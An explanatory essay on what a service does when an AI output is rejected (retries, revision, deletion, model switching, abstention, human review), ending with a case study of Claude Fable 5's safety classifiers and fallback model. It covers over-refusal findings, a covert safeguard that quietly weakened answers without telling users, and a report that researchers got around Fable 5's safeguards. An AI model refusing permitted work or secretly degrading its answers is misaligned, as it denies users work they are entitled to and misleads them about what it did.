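| First retry | 820 | 558 | 41 (7%) |
| Second retry | 262 | 96 | 29 (30%) |
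| Third retry | 165 | 52 | 20 (38%) |

The first retry mostly helps articles whose good summaries the gate rejected by mistake. After that, over 90% of the remaining articles are hard. With unlimited retries, the service would deliver about 194 bad summaries a day, compared with 60 if it never retried.

Those figures assume that the gate's errors on different attempts are independent. If the model keeps making a mistake that the gate can't detect, the result will be worse. If the gate keeps rejecting good summaries of an article for the same reason, retrying will recover fewer of them.

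The best number of retries depends on what the service falls back on when every attempt is rejected. With the earlier figures, a bad summary counts as 20 units of harm and a retry as 0.2. If the fallback is the article's opening paragraph, at 1 unit, the service does best with no retries. Its daily total is then 2,020 units, and one retry would raise it to about 2,450. If the fallback is a human review, at 5 units, one retry lowers the total from 5,300 to about 3,500, and a second raises it slightly.

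Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern when models wrote programs. They generated 200 programs for each problem and assumed that a system would deliver the first one to pass a basic set of tests. They then used a larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. The share of delivered programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems quickly and the hard ones remained.

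When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their basic tests also never rejected a correct program, so every retry replaced a program that was actually wrong.

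They also worked out that no number of retries will let a weak model match a strong one if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's *passing* attempts.

### Revising

The service can give the model its rejected summary and a description of what is wrong, instead of starting again. The quality of the revision depends heavily on that description. If the summary gives the wrong figure for a loss, specific feedback would be "The summary gives the loss as $3 million, but the article gives $30 million." Vague feedback would be "The summary contains an error." Mistaken feedback would object to a correctly rounded figure, such as "about $30 million" when the article gives $29.6 million.

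*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared specific and vague feedback on questions with known answers. A model had up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback after each wrong answer. The vague feedback was just "The answer is wrong!" For the specific feedback, GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

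With specific feedback, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after the last round, 26.7 percentage points more than with vague feedback. That is a difference of only eight problems, because the competition had 30. On a set of science questions, the difference was 10.6 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even with specific feedback, every model did worse than it could have if it had used all of that feedback. Another model classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not acting on clear and accurate feedback.

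The experiment favored revision by sending back only wrong answers, so revision could never spoil a correct one. A gate would send back some good outputs too. In the running example, 480 of the 820 rejected summaries are good, and each would come with a complaint that is at least partly mistaken.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how much damage such complaints can do. Researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Across three stages of its training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revising all 820 summaries would spoil between 105 and 155 good ones and repair about 20 bad ones. The rates for summaries may well be different, since the chemistry model got no explanation of what was wrong. But an explanation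 can also do harm if the judge that wrote it lacked the necessary material, as in the revision tests by Kumar and colleagues.

Models can gain a little from criticising their own work, but not reliably. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) added a step in which a model critiques its solution to a mathematics problem before refining it. On one test, this raised a small model's accuracy from 55.6% to 58.0%, and a larger model made smaller gains. In its review of earlier research, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) notes that self-correction without outside feedback can fail to improve answers on reasoning tasks.

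A revision that fixes the error may still lose when a judge compares it with another revision on overall quality. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested revisions of outputs with planted errors. In one comparison, revisions fixed 97.2% of the errors when the model had specific user feedback and 86.6% when it didn't. Yet judge models preferred the revisions made without feedback, by 55% to 33% for the larger of two revising models. In tests with real user complaints, when only that model's revision with feedback had dealt with the complaint, the judges preferred its revision without feedback 63% of the time.

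The summary service should therefore check a revision against the criterion that the original failed, rather than ask a judge which version is better. It should also check every sentence that changed, because correcting one error can introduce another elsewhere. A revision costs about as much as a retry, plus the cost of the longer prompt and the judge's explanation.

If a revision repeats the rejected error, raising the temperature may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues raised it by 0.15 each round and saw minimal improvement. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already proved wrong helped more. A new summary is unlikely to match an earlier one word for word, so the service could instead discard any version that contains the same false claim.

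### Deleting unsupported claims

When a summary makes five claims and one is false, the service can delete the false one and deliver the rest. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) developed a way to choose how much to delete. One model splits the answer into claims, a scorer rates each claim, and the system removes those with low scores. A model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

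A small set of labelled answers determines the threshold. For each labelled answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Removing every claim that scores $r_i$ or less would leave only true claims in that answer. To make at least a share $1-\alpha$ of answers entirely correct, the method sorts the values from $n$ labelled answers and uses the one in position

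$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine labelled summaries have these values, in order: 0, 0, 0.21, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.93. For a target of 80%, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.70. If the next summary resembles the labelled ones, its own value is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the order. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth value, in which case every claim that survives is true.

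Here is what the threshold would do to a new summary with five claims (the scores are invented):

| Claim | Score | Does the article support it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company lost $30 million | 0.97 | Yes | Keep |
| It will close a factory | 0.91 | Yes | Keep |
| The factory employs 400 people | 0.78 | Yes | Keep |
| The company dates from 1987 | 0.62 | No | Delete |
| The closure may happen in March | 0.55 | Yes | Delete |

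The summary loses two of its five claims, the false founding date and the true March date. A better scorer would have scored the March date higher than the founding date, and a threshold between the two scores would then have kept all four true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory. They used 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims themselves. The best scorer generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained each claim. These are approximate results:

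| Task | Gain in answers with no false claims | Claims removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | From 25% to 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 15 percentage points | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 15 percentage points | A tenth |

Filtering out half the claims can leave very little. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version kept only his dates and the fact that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

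As with conformal risk control, the guarantee holds on average over possible labelled samples. With only 25 answers to set the threshold, the share of fully correct answers varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A service that aimed for 80% could easily get 71%. The guarantee also counts an empty answer as correct.

Later work has extended the method to answers based on retrieved documents and looked more closely at how much content survives. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines whether the filtered answer is still useful as well as correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions that need several rounds of searching, and measures both the share of content kept and the share of answers that are fully supported. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026)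 studies a model that decides for itself what to search for. Stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims in them, but those answers were more often fully supported, so the improvement didn't come only from counting empty answers as correct.

Deletion can also break the links between claims. If a filter removes "It will close a factory" but keeps "The factory employs 400 people", the reader won't know which factory the second sentence refers to. The problem is worse in a mathematical argument, where each step may rest on the one before. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to such reasoning.

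For the summary service, deletion suits added facts such as the founding date. It is less useful for a wrong figure, because the reader probably needs the right one. It could be dangerous when it removes a qualification. If the article reports that a drug worked "but only in mice", and the filter removes "only in mice" as a separate claim, the summary becomes misleading. The model that joins the remaining claims can also make new errors. A service that already scores each claim needs only to add splitting and rewriting, but the counting method used with GPT-4 needs five extra answers every time.

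### Switching models

If a model keeps failing on an article, a different one may do better. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* tested this on M2M, a family of translation models in three sizes, and SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate them. When one model produced a badly wrong translation, the researchers sent the source sentence to another model.

The researchers distinguished oscillating translations, in which the model repeats a phrase over and over, from detached ones, which have little to do with the source. Other models from the same family fixed oscillating translations more often than detached ones. The researchers attributed this to the M2M models' shared training data, which tended to make them go wrong on the same sentences. Some models produced the same toxic text for different sources, and the researchers found exact copies of it in the web data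 behind the training set.

Switching to a larger M2M model wasn't an effective remedy, although the larger models made these errors less often overall. Two models from outside the family, ChatGPT and the translation model NLLB, did much better. Both improved the quality of the failed translations, and NLLB was generally better for languages with little or moderate training data. ChatGPT almost eliminated the oscillating translations, but the researchers couldn't check it for detached ones in the same way because they had no access to its internals. These models are old now, but the risk from shared training data remains.

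The running example makes it clear why the second model's errors have to differ from the first's. The gate correctly rejects 340 bad summaries a day. Suppose the service sends those articles to a second model that also fails on 4% of all articles:

| How the second model fails | Bad replacements for the 340 | Bad replacements that pass the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently of the first | 14 | 2 |
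| On 80% of the same articles | 272 | 41 |

The two versions of the second model have the same overall error rate, so that rate is a poor guide to how useful a model will be as a fallback. The operator should test candidates on articles where the first model has already failed.

Switching models can also save money, by using a cheap model for most texts. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, first translated every text with a model of 7 billion parameters. CometKiwi then scored the translations without references, and the texts with the worst scores went to a model of 70 billion parameters. The larger model was better on average but produced the better translation of only 43% of texts, as judged by an automatic scorer.

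As a check on the result, people rated translations of 500 English texts into Spanish and Japanese. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between using the larger model for 30% to 50% of the texts and using it for all of them, though that doesn't prove the quality was equal. According to the automatic scorer, choosing texts by their length or by the small model's own confidence did about as well as choosing at random.

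Farinhas and colleagues also calculate when such a system stops saving computation. If the small model, the scorer and the large model have $N_S$, $N_{QE}$ and $N_L$ parameters, and all the translations are about equally long, the system does less work than the large model alone as long as the share of texts sent to the large model is below

$$1 - \frac{N_S + N_{QE}}{N_L}.$$

If a model with 7 billion parameters writes each text, one with 0.5 billion judges it, and one with 70 billion rewrites those that are rejected, this saves computation over using the large model for everything as long as fewer than about 89% of the texts are rejected. Sending 30% to 50% of the texts to the large model would take about 41% to 61% of the computation needed to use it for all of them. These figures assume that the computation per text is proportional to the number of parameters.

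Farinhas and colleagues also found that their method worked when both models came from the same family. This seems to conflict with the M2M results, but the goals were different. A larger model from the same family can improve the average quality of weak translations and still fail on the few sentences that every model in the family translates badly. Their method also ranks a whole batch of texts before sending any to the larger model, so a service that handles one request at a time would need a fixed threshold, which it could set from recent scores. Translation has unusually good scorers, so the savings may be smaller for summaries or advice.

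(Some services also switch models when a request might be dangerous, which is a separate problem from a poor output.)

### Choosing a replacement and scoring it

A judge that checks separate criteria can often identify the kind of error, but one rejected summary rarely reveals whether the model was unlucky. A second rejection is better evidence. In the example with 500 hard articles, 42% of the articles are hard after one rejection and 91% after two, so a service that has retried once should usually try something else. These limits are a reasonable starting point for the summary service, and the operator can adjust them after testing:

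| Likely cause | Replacement | Attempts | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad luck, such as a repeated phrase | Retry at a temperature above 0 | One, or none if the final fallback is cheap | The whole new summary |
| A specific error that the article can correct | Revise, quoting the relevant passage | One, or two if the first makes clear progress | The original error and every changed sentence |
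| An added fact that readers don't need | Delete the claim | One | Whether the remaining text still makes sense and keeps its qualifications |
| A kind of article that the model handles badly | Switch to a model with different weaknesses | One | The whole new summary |
| A source that is missing or unreadable | None of these | None | Whether the source can be recovered |

The limits should apply to all attempts at summarizing an article combined, because each retry, revision or switch of model is another chance for a bad summary to pass.

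Every replacement needs scoring because articles whose summaries were rejected are harder than average. In the same example, 276 of the 820 first retries (34%) would be bad. Delivering them all unscored would add 276 bad summaries to the 60 the service already misses. Scoring them first would add only 41.

The gate should also be stricter with a replacement than with a first attempt. The scorer's probabilities are calibrated on first attempts, of which 4% are bad, but 34% of these retries are bad, which multiplies the odds of a bad summary by about 12. A retry that the scorer gives a 3% probability of being bad would therefore have a true probability of about 27%. To apply a true threshold of 5%, the gate would have to reject any retry with an uncorrected probability above about 0.4%. The operator can avoid this correction by labelling a sample of replacements and using it to set a separate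 threshold for them.

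## Withholding an output or passing it to a person

When the service has used up its attempts to summarize an article, it still has to show the reader something, even if only an empty space. The operator has to choose this default in advance because most rejections happen when nobody is watching.

### What makes a default safe

A default is safe if its harm is known, bounded and independent of the failure that triggered it. Showing an article's opening paragraph in place of a rejected summary usually meets all three conditions. The operator can read a few hundred opening paragraphs to find out how useful they are. A reader who gets one normally loses only some convenience. The summariser's mistakes can't affect the paragraph, because a journalist wrote it before the summariser ran.

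The easiest condition to overlook is independence, which means that the cause of a rejection doesn't also break the default. If a summary was bad because the article arrived garbled, the article's opening paragraph may be garbled too, so showing it instead may not help. An apology written by the same model can contain a new false claim. Human review can fix one bad summary, but if a fault makes the gate reject everything, reviewers who expect 820 items a day will get 10,000. Operators should check that the default still works under each likely cause of rejection.

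Showing nothing can be the most harmful choice. Suppose an article announces a baby formula recall, and the gate rejects a summary that gives the wrong batch number. If the service shows nothing, some parents will keep using the formula. If showing nothing does 30 units of harm and a bad summary does 20, the cost rule sets the threshold for withholding at 30/20. No probability can be that high, so the service should never withhold the summary. But a wrong batch number is also harmful, so the operator should change what the service shows after a rejection. Showing the recall notice itself, at 1 unit of harm, brings the threshold back to 5%. A health service that rejects an answer about chest pain should immediately show a message, approved by clinicians in advance, on how to get urgent help.

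| Default | When it works | How it can do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | The user can read and use the source | A translation user may not understand it |
| Nothing | The output was an optional extra | The user misses a warning |
| Fixed message | Almost any failure, including an outage | It doesn't help with the particular request |
| Limited answer | Part of the output is well supported | The missing part may change the meaning |
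| "I don't know" | No reliable answer is available | The model may decline questions it could have answered |
| A person | Mistakes are costly and the user can wait | The answer may come too late |

### Two products that could safely show less

Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggested short answers to emails, could easily default to showing no suggestions because users could always type their own replies. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a small neural network that ran first on each email and estimated the probability that the recipient would reply from a phone. Its inputs were the words in the email and signals such as whether the recipient had answered that sender before. The larger model, which generated the suggestions, ran only if the probability exceeded a threshold. The system made suggestions for about 11% of messages.

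The developers didn't need anyone to label the training data, because they could see which emails people had answered. But those labels show whether people wanted to reply, not whether a suggestion would be good. To control quality, the developers had the system choose its suggestions from a prepared set of sentences. Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth showing slightly too many suggestions, since users can easily ignore the ones they don't want.

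Apple's summaries of phone notifications could do more damage. One condensed a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", and another turned a report about an arrest warrant into "Netanyahu arrested", according to the software developer Willison. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reported that the BBC complained in December 2024 about false headlines beside its logo. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported that Apple responded in January by switching off summaries for news and entertainment apps, putting the remaining summaries in italics and adding a warning that they might contain errors.

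Suspending a whole category of summaries is a crude gate, but it doesn't need a scorer. It makes sense when summaries in the category are bad often enough to exceed the threshold and there is a good default. Apple had one, since the phone could show the publisher's own headline.

9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that the news summaries came back with iOS 26 later that year. The main change was a large red disclaimer, according to a review of the test version quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. A disclaimer doesn't make the summaries more accurate, and readers who glance at a locked phone are unlikely to check the original headline. Willison argued that headline summaries need human review, but that would be hard to arrange when each phone generates its own summaries.

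### Relying on the model to decline

A service can also let the model decide when to answer "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and provides the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. A model could pass by asking for the weight or explaining what was missing.

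Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models given extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to decide which responses counted as abstentions. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be real. Giving models a list of situations in which to abstain helped and caused few needless refusals.

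Those models are old, and later evidence on reasoning is mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for a robot along with images of the scene. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing and 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort lowered abstention in the GPT-5.4 family. But in *CLEAR* (2026), prompting models to reason step by step increased abstention on medical questions for most of 17 models. The models in *CLEAR* could choose an option such as "I don't know", which may explain part of the difference, though offering that option isn't always enough. When clinical information was missing in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-4o chose to abstain in 38% of cases and GPT-5 in 19%.

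A high abstention rate isn't necessarily a success either. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both included an option to abstain. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra.

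The paper's overall scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened when the right answer was available:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained when the right answer was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was among the options, which seems too harsh. Compared with Sol, Astra gave 24 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 39 fewer wrong ones. Astra's behaviour was better if a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as no answer. The questions were also hard, and language models wrote and checked them without expert review, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

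Needless abstention is a more serious problem for easier questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. The paper proposes that a model that declines should at least tell users where to find reliable information.

Counting only false answers can therefore put a nearly useless model at the top. In Artificial Analysis' September 2026 ranking, *All evaluations*, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer. The company's main index is more informative because it rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on it and answered 67% of questions correctly. If the index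 is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% wrongly and declined 9%.

Under that rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Many tests don't subtract points for a wrong answer, so guessing is always better than not answering, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such tests help keep models guessing. A service where a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as no answer needs a 95% chance of being right before it answers.

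Telling a model in the prompt how confident it must be to answer doesn't reliably work. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an instruction to abstain made open models decline more often, but they didn't follow the stated threshold. The abstention rate also depended heavily on the definition. For one model, a grader judged 20% of replies to be abstentions, but the rate was 1% when only explicit declarations counted. The tests covered short factual questions and models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. An operator who wants a particular threshold should still put it in the gate and test it there, and treat the model's own abstentions as a bonus.

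### Giving a limited answer

Sometimes a model can answer part of a request safely. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this when a request might be dangerous, a method it calls safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response. The model answers harmless questions fully. On restricted subjects it gives only general information, such as a broad overview of how car thieves operate. When even that would be unsafe, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative.

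During training, one program scores the safety of each response, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a useful overview has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. But the formula doesn't enforce a strict safety limit, so a more detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and a slight violation, $s = 0.7$, would get 0.63 and score higher than the overview. A gate with a separate safety threshold could still reject that answer.

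Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, then compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Outside reviewers judged responses to 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completion |
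| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, different training | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The top row is better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. The remaining failures also tended to be less severe. An automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, OpenAI was testing its own method. In the controlled comparison, its automatic graders also found slightly more failures with this method on malicious requests about illicit acts.

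Limited answers are harder to count than refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs raters to count a response as a refusal if it appears helpful but withholds the core information. *EmoRSS* (2026) studied harmless requests from users who expressed strong emotion, and found that some replies acknowledged the emotion without answering the question. Llama 3.1 8B substantively answered 98 of 128 such requests, and 112 after an intervention. A count of explicit refusals would have missed part of that gain.

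Adding a protective layer can make needless refusals much more common. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that one such layer made the model Gemma fully refuse more than half of the safe prompts in a test set. If refusal is necessary, a better message can make it more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

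For the summary service, a limited answer could be two well-supported claims and a link to the article. If a model writes this answer, the gate has to score it like any other replacement, and the service still needs a default in case the answer fails.

### Sending an output to a person

Reviewing the day's 820 rejected summaries at three minutes each takes 41 hours, or about seven hours each for six reviewers. Reviewing only the 336 most suspicious takes about 17 hours.

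Reviewers also need spare time, because rejections arrive unevenly. In a simple queueing model, with one reviewer who can handle $\mu$ items an hour and $\lambda$ items arriving at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

If a reviewer can handle 20 items an hour, items would come back after an average of 15 minutes when 16 arrive each hour, and after an average of an hour when 19 do. At 20 or more, the queue would keep growing. These figures assume that some reviews take much longer than others. A team sharing one queue would return items sooner, but any team slows down sharply as it approaches full capacity.

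So the service should show the article's opening paragraph while a summary awaits review, and replace it with the summary if a reviewer approves. A summary that nobody has reviewed after, say, two hours can leave the queue, since few people will still be reading the article.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they judge 90% of both the good and the bad summaries correctly, they would recover 432 of the 480 good summaries that the gate wrongly rejected, but also release 34 of the 340 bad ones. With the 60 bad summaries that already pass the gate, readers would get 94 a day, or 0.97% of those delivered instead of 0.65%. At 20 units of harm each, the 34 errors add an average of about 0.8 units of harm per review.

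People who check a computer's suggestions also tend to accept them, which is known as automation bias. Its effect depends on what the screen shows. If every item is marked "rejected" and reviewers accept that mark without checking in 30% of cases, they will recover about 302 good summaries instead of 432. If the screen shows a rewritten summary with an "approve" button, the same bias lets bad summaries through. In the example with hard articles, 276 of the 820 first retries were bad, so approving 10% of the retries unread would release about 28 bad summaries.

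A reviewer therefore needs enough on the screen to reach an independent verdict:

- the whole article, with the passages closest to each claim marked
- the whole summary, so that a second error doesn't escape because the gate flagged only the first
- the written rule for borderline cases, such as whether "about $30 million" is acceptable
- what the reader will see if the reviewer withholds the summary

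The gate's score and complaint should appear only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. This takes longer, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that a judge's explanation can be convincing and wrong. To measure automation bias, the operator can put summaries with known labels in the queue and randomly mark some of them "rejected". If reviewers release good summaries less often when they are marked, the reviewers are relying on the mark too much.

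### When the scorer fails

Sometimes the judge model doesn't return a score in time, so the gate has nothing to compare with its threshold. The operator still knows the base rate. An unscored summary has a 4% chance of being bad, so delivering it does $0.04 \times 20 = 0.8$ units of harm on average. Delivering the opening paragraph instead does 1 unit, so the service should deliver the summary, though the difference is small. In a medical service where a bad summary does 200 units of harm, the average would be 8, and the service should withhold it. Engineers call delivering an unscored output *failing open* and withholding it *failing closed*.

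This calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random, but long articles take longer to judge and may also be harder to summarise. If 10% of the summaries that time out are bad, delivering one does 2 units of harm on average, and the opening paragraph becomes the better choice. To estimate the actual percentage, the operator can score those summaries later without a time limit and have people check a sample.

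A long outage affects far more readers. In two hours the service writes about 833 summaries. Delivering them all unscored would let through about 33 bad ones, compared with five when the gate is working. Reviewers couldn't take over, because checking 833 summaries would take about 42 hours of work. A small classifier on the operator's own hardware is a more practical backup, if it has its own tested threshold.

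An unreadable answer from the judge deserves more suspicion than a timeout, because the text being judged may have caused it. For example, a judge that should return a number may return a paragraph or a refusal because the article contains instructions aimed at AI systems, or describes a crime that the judge model won't discuss. The service can ask once more, and treat the summary as rejected if the second answer is also unreadable.

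The program also has to distinguish a missing score from a score of zero. If the score is the probability that a summary is bad, and the code replaces missing scores with 0, the gate will pass every unscored summary. The operator can catch this mistake before launch by switching the scorer off and checking what readers would see.

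## A deployed example: Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Claude Fable 5's gate rejects requests because an answer might help someone do harm, not because the answer would be poor. It checks requests as well as outputs, so it can reject a request before the model writes anything. Otherwise it has the same parts as the summary service's gate: a scorer, a threshold and a fallback. The AI company Anthropic launched the gate in June 2026 and has revised it several times since.

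### Who answers a flagged request

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each exchange. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. The classifiers also flagged distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

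Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe monitors the model's activations on all traffic and sends any exchange that seems related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the gate blocks the exchange.

The classifier receives only the requests the probe flags, so it can't catch a dangerous request the probe misses. The probe can raise many false alarms as long as it rarely misses, because the classifier clears most of the harmless requests it receives. As an invented example, suppose the probe flags 98% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 93% of all dangerous requests and only 0.5%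 of harmless ones.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

A block can also come partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, Opus can continue from the partial text if the reply is streaming (shown as the model writes it); otherwise it starts again. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, states that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, but that can't be true when the block comes mid-answer.

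Anthropic has since put similar gates on other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for two of them, which differ by topic:

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve good or harmful ends | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
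| Building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | An Opus model may answer in Anthropic's apps | Nobody answers | Nobody answers |

Anthropic wants a fallback model that is nearly as good as the first at everything except the dangerous task, whereas the summary service's fallback has to succeed where the first model fails. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently that the company considers the model's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

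### Why the gate blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests by risk. Asking for a chain of software exploits is harmful. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because defenders need to find them too. The next band, which Anthropic calls the *safety margin*, contains requests with only a small chance of being harmful. The gate blocks all three kinds and lets through only requests that look clearly safe. Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

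With a wide margin, the gate still blocks a harmful request if the classifier slightly underestimates its risk. Someone who gets just past the gate probably gets only harmless content.

Under the cost rule, the threshold should be very low when a miss could be catastrophic and the fallback is good. If a dangerous answer did 100,000 units of harm and switching to Opus did the user 1 unit of harm, the gate should block any request with more than a 0.001% chance of being dangerous. But switching affects some users more than others. A person asking about a blood test may hardly notice it, while a biologist may lose the better model for most of a day's work.

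Anthropic's other option was to hold Fable 5 back until the classifiers improved. It estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

### The launch and a safeguard that users couldn't see

At the launch on 9 June, the gate sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain this was enough. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

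Anthropic handled requests about building frontier language models differently. According to the original system card, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself but less effectively, and users wouldn't be able to see this. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's activations or weights. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

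Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but only in a 319-page document. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from open-model researchers and from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. They argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic apologised on 10 June and promised to make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for the other topics. In the next day's changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic noted that an earlier version described the original safeguard.

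The 0.03% figure is an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, whether rightly or wrongly. If "traffic" means requests, the safeguard would act on 300 in every million, and any number of those could be harmless. A notice at least lets users complain about a mistake. Without one, a researcher who got a weakened answer would probably have blamed the prompt or the model, and Anthropic would have heard about few of its false rejections.

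### A stricter classifier in July

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

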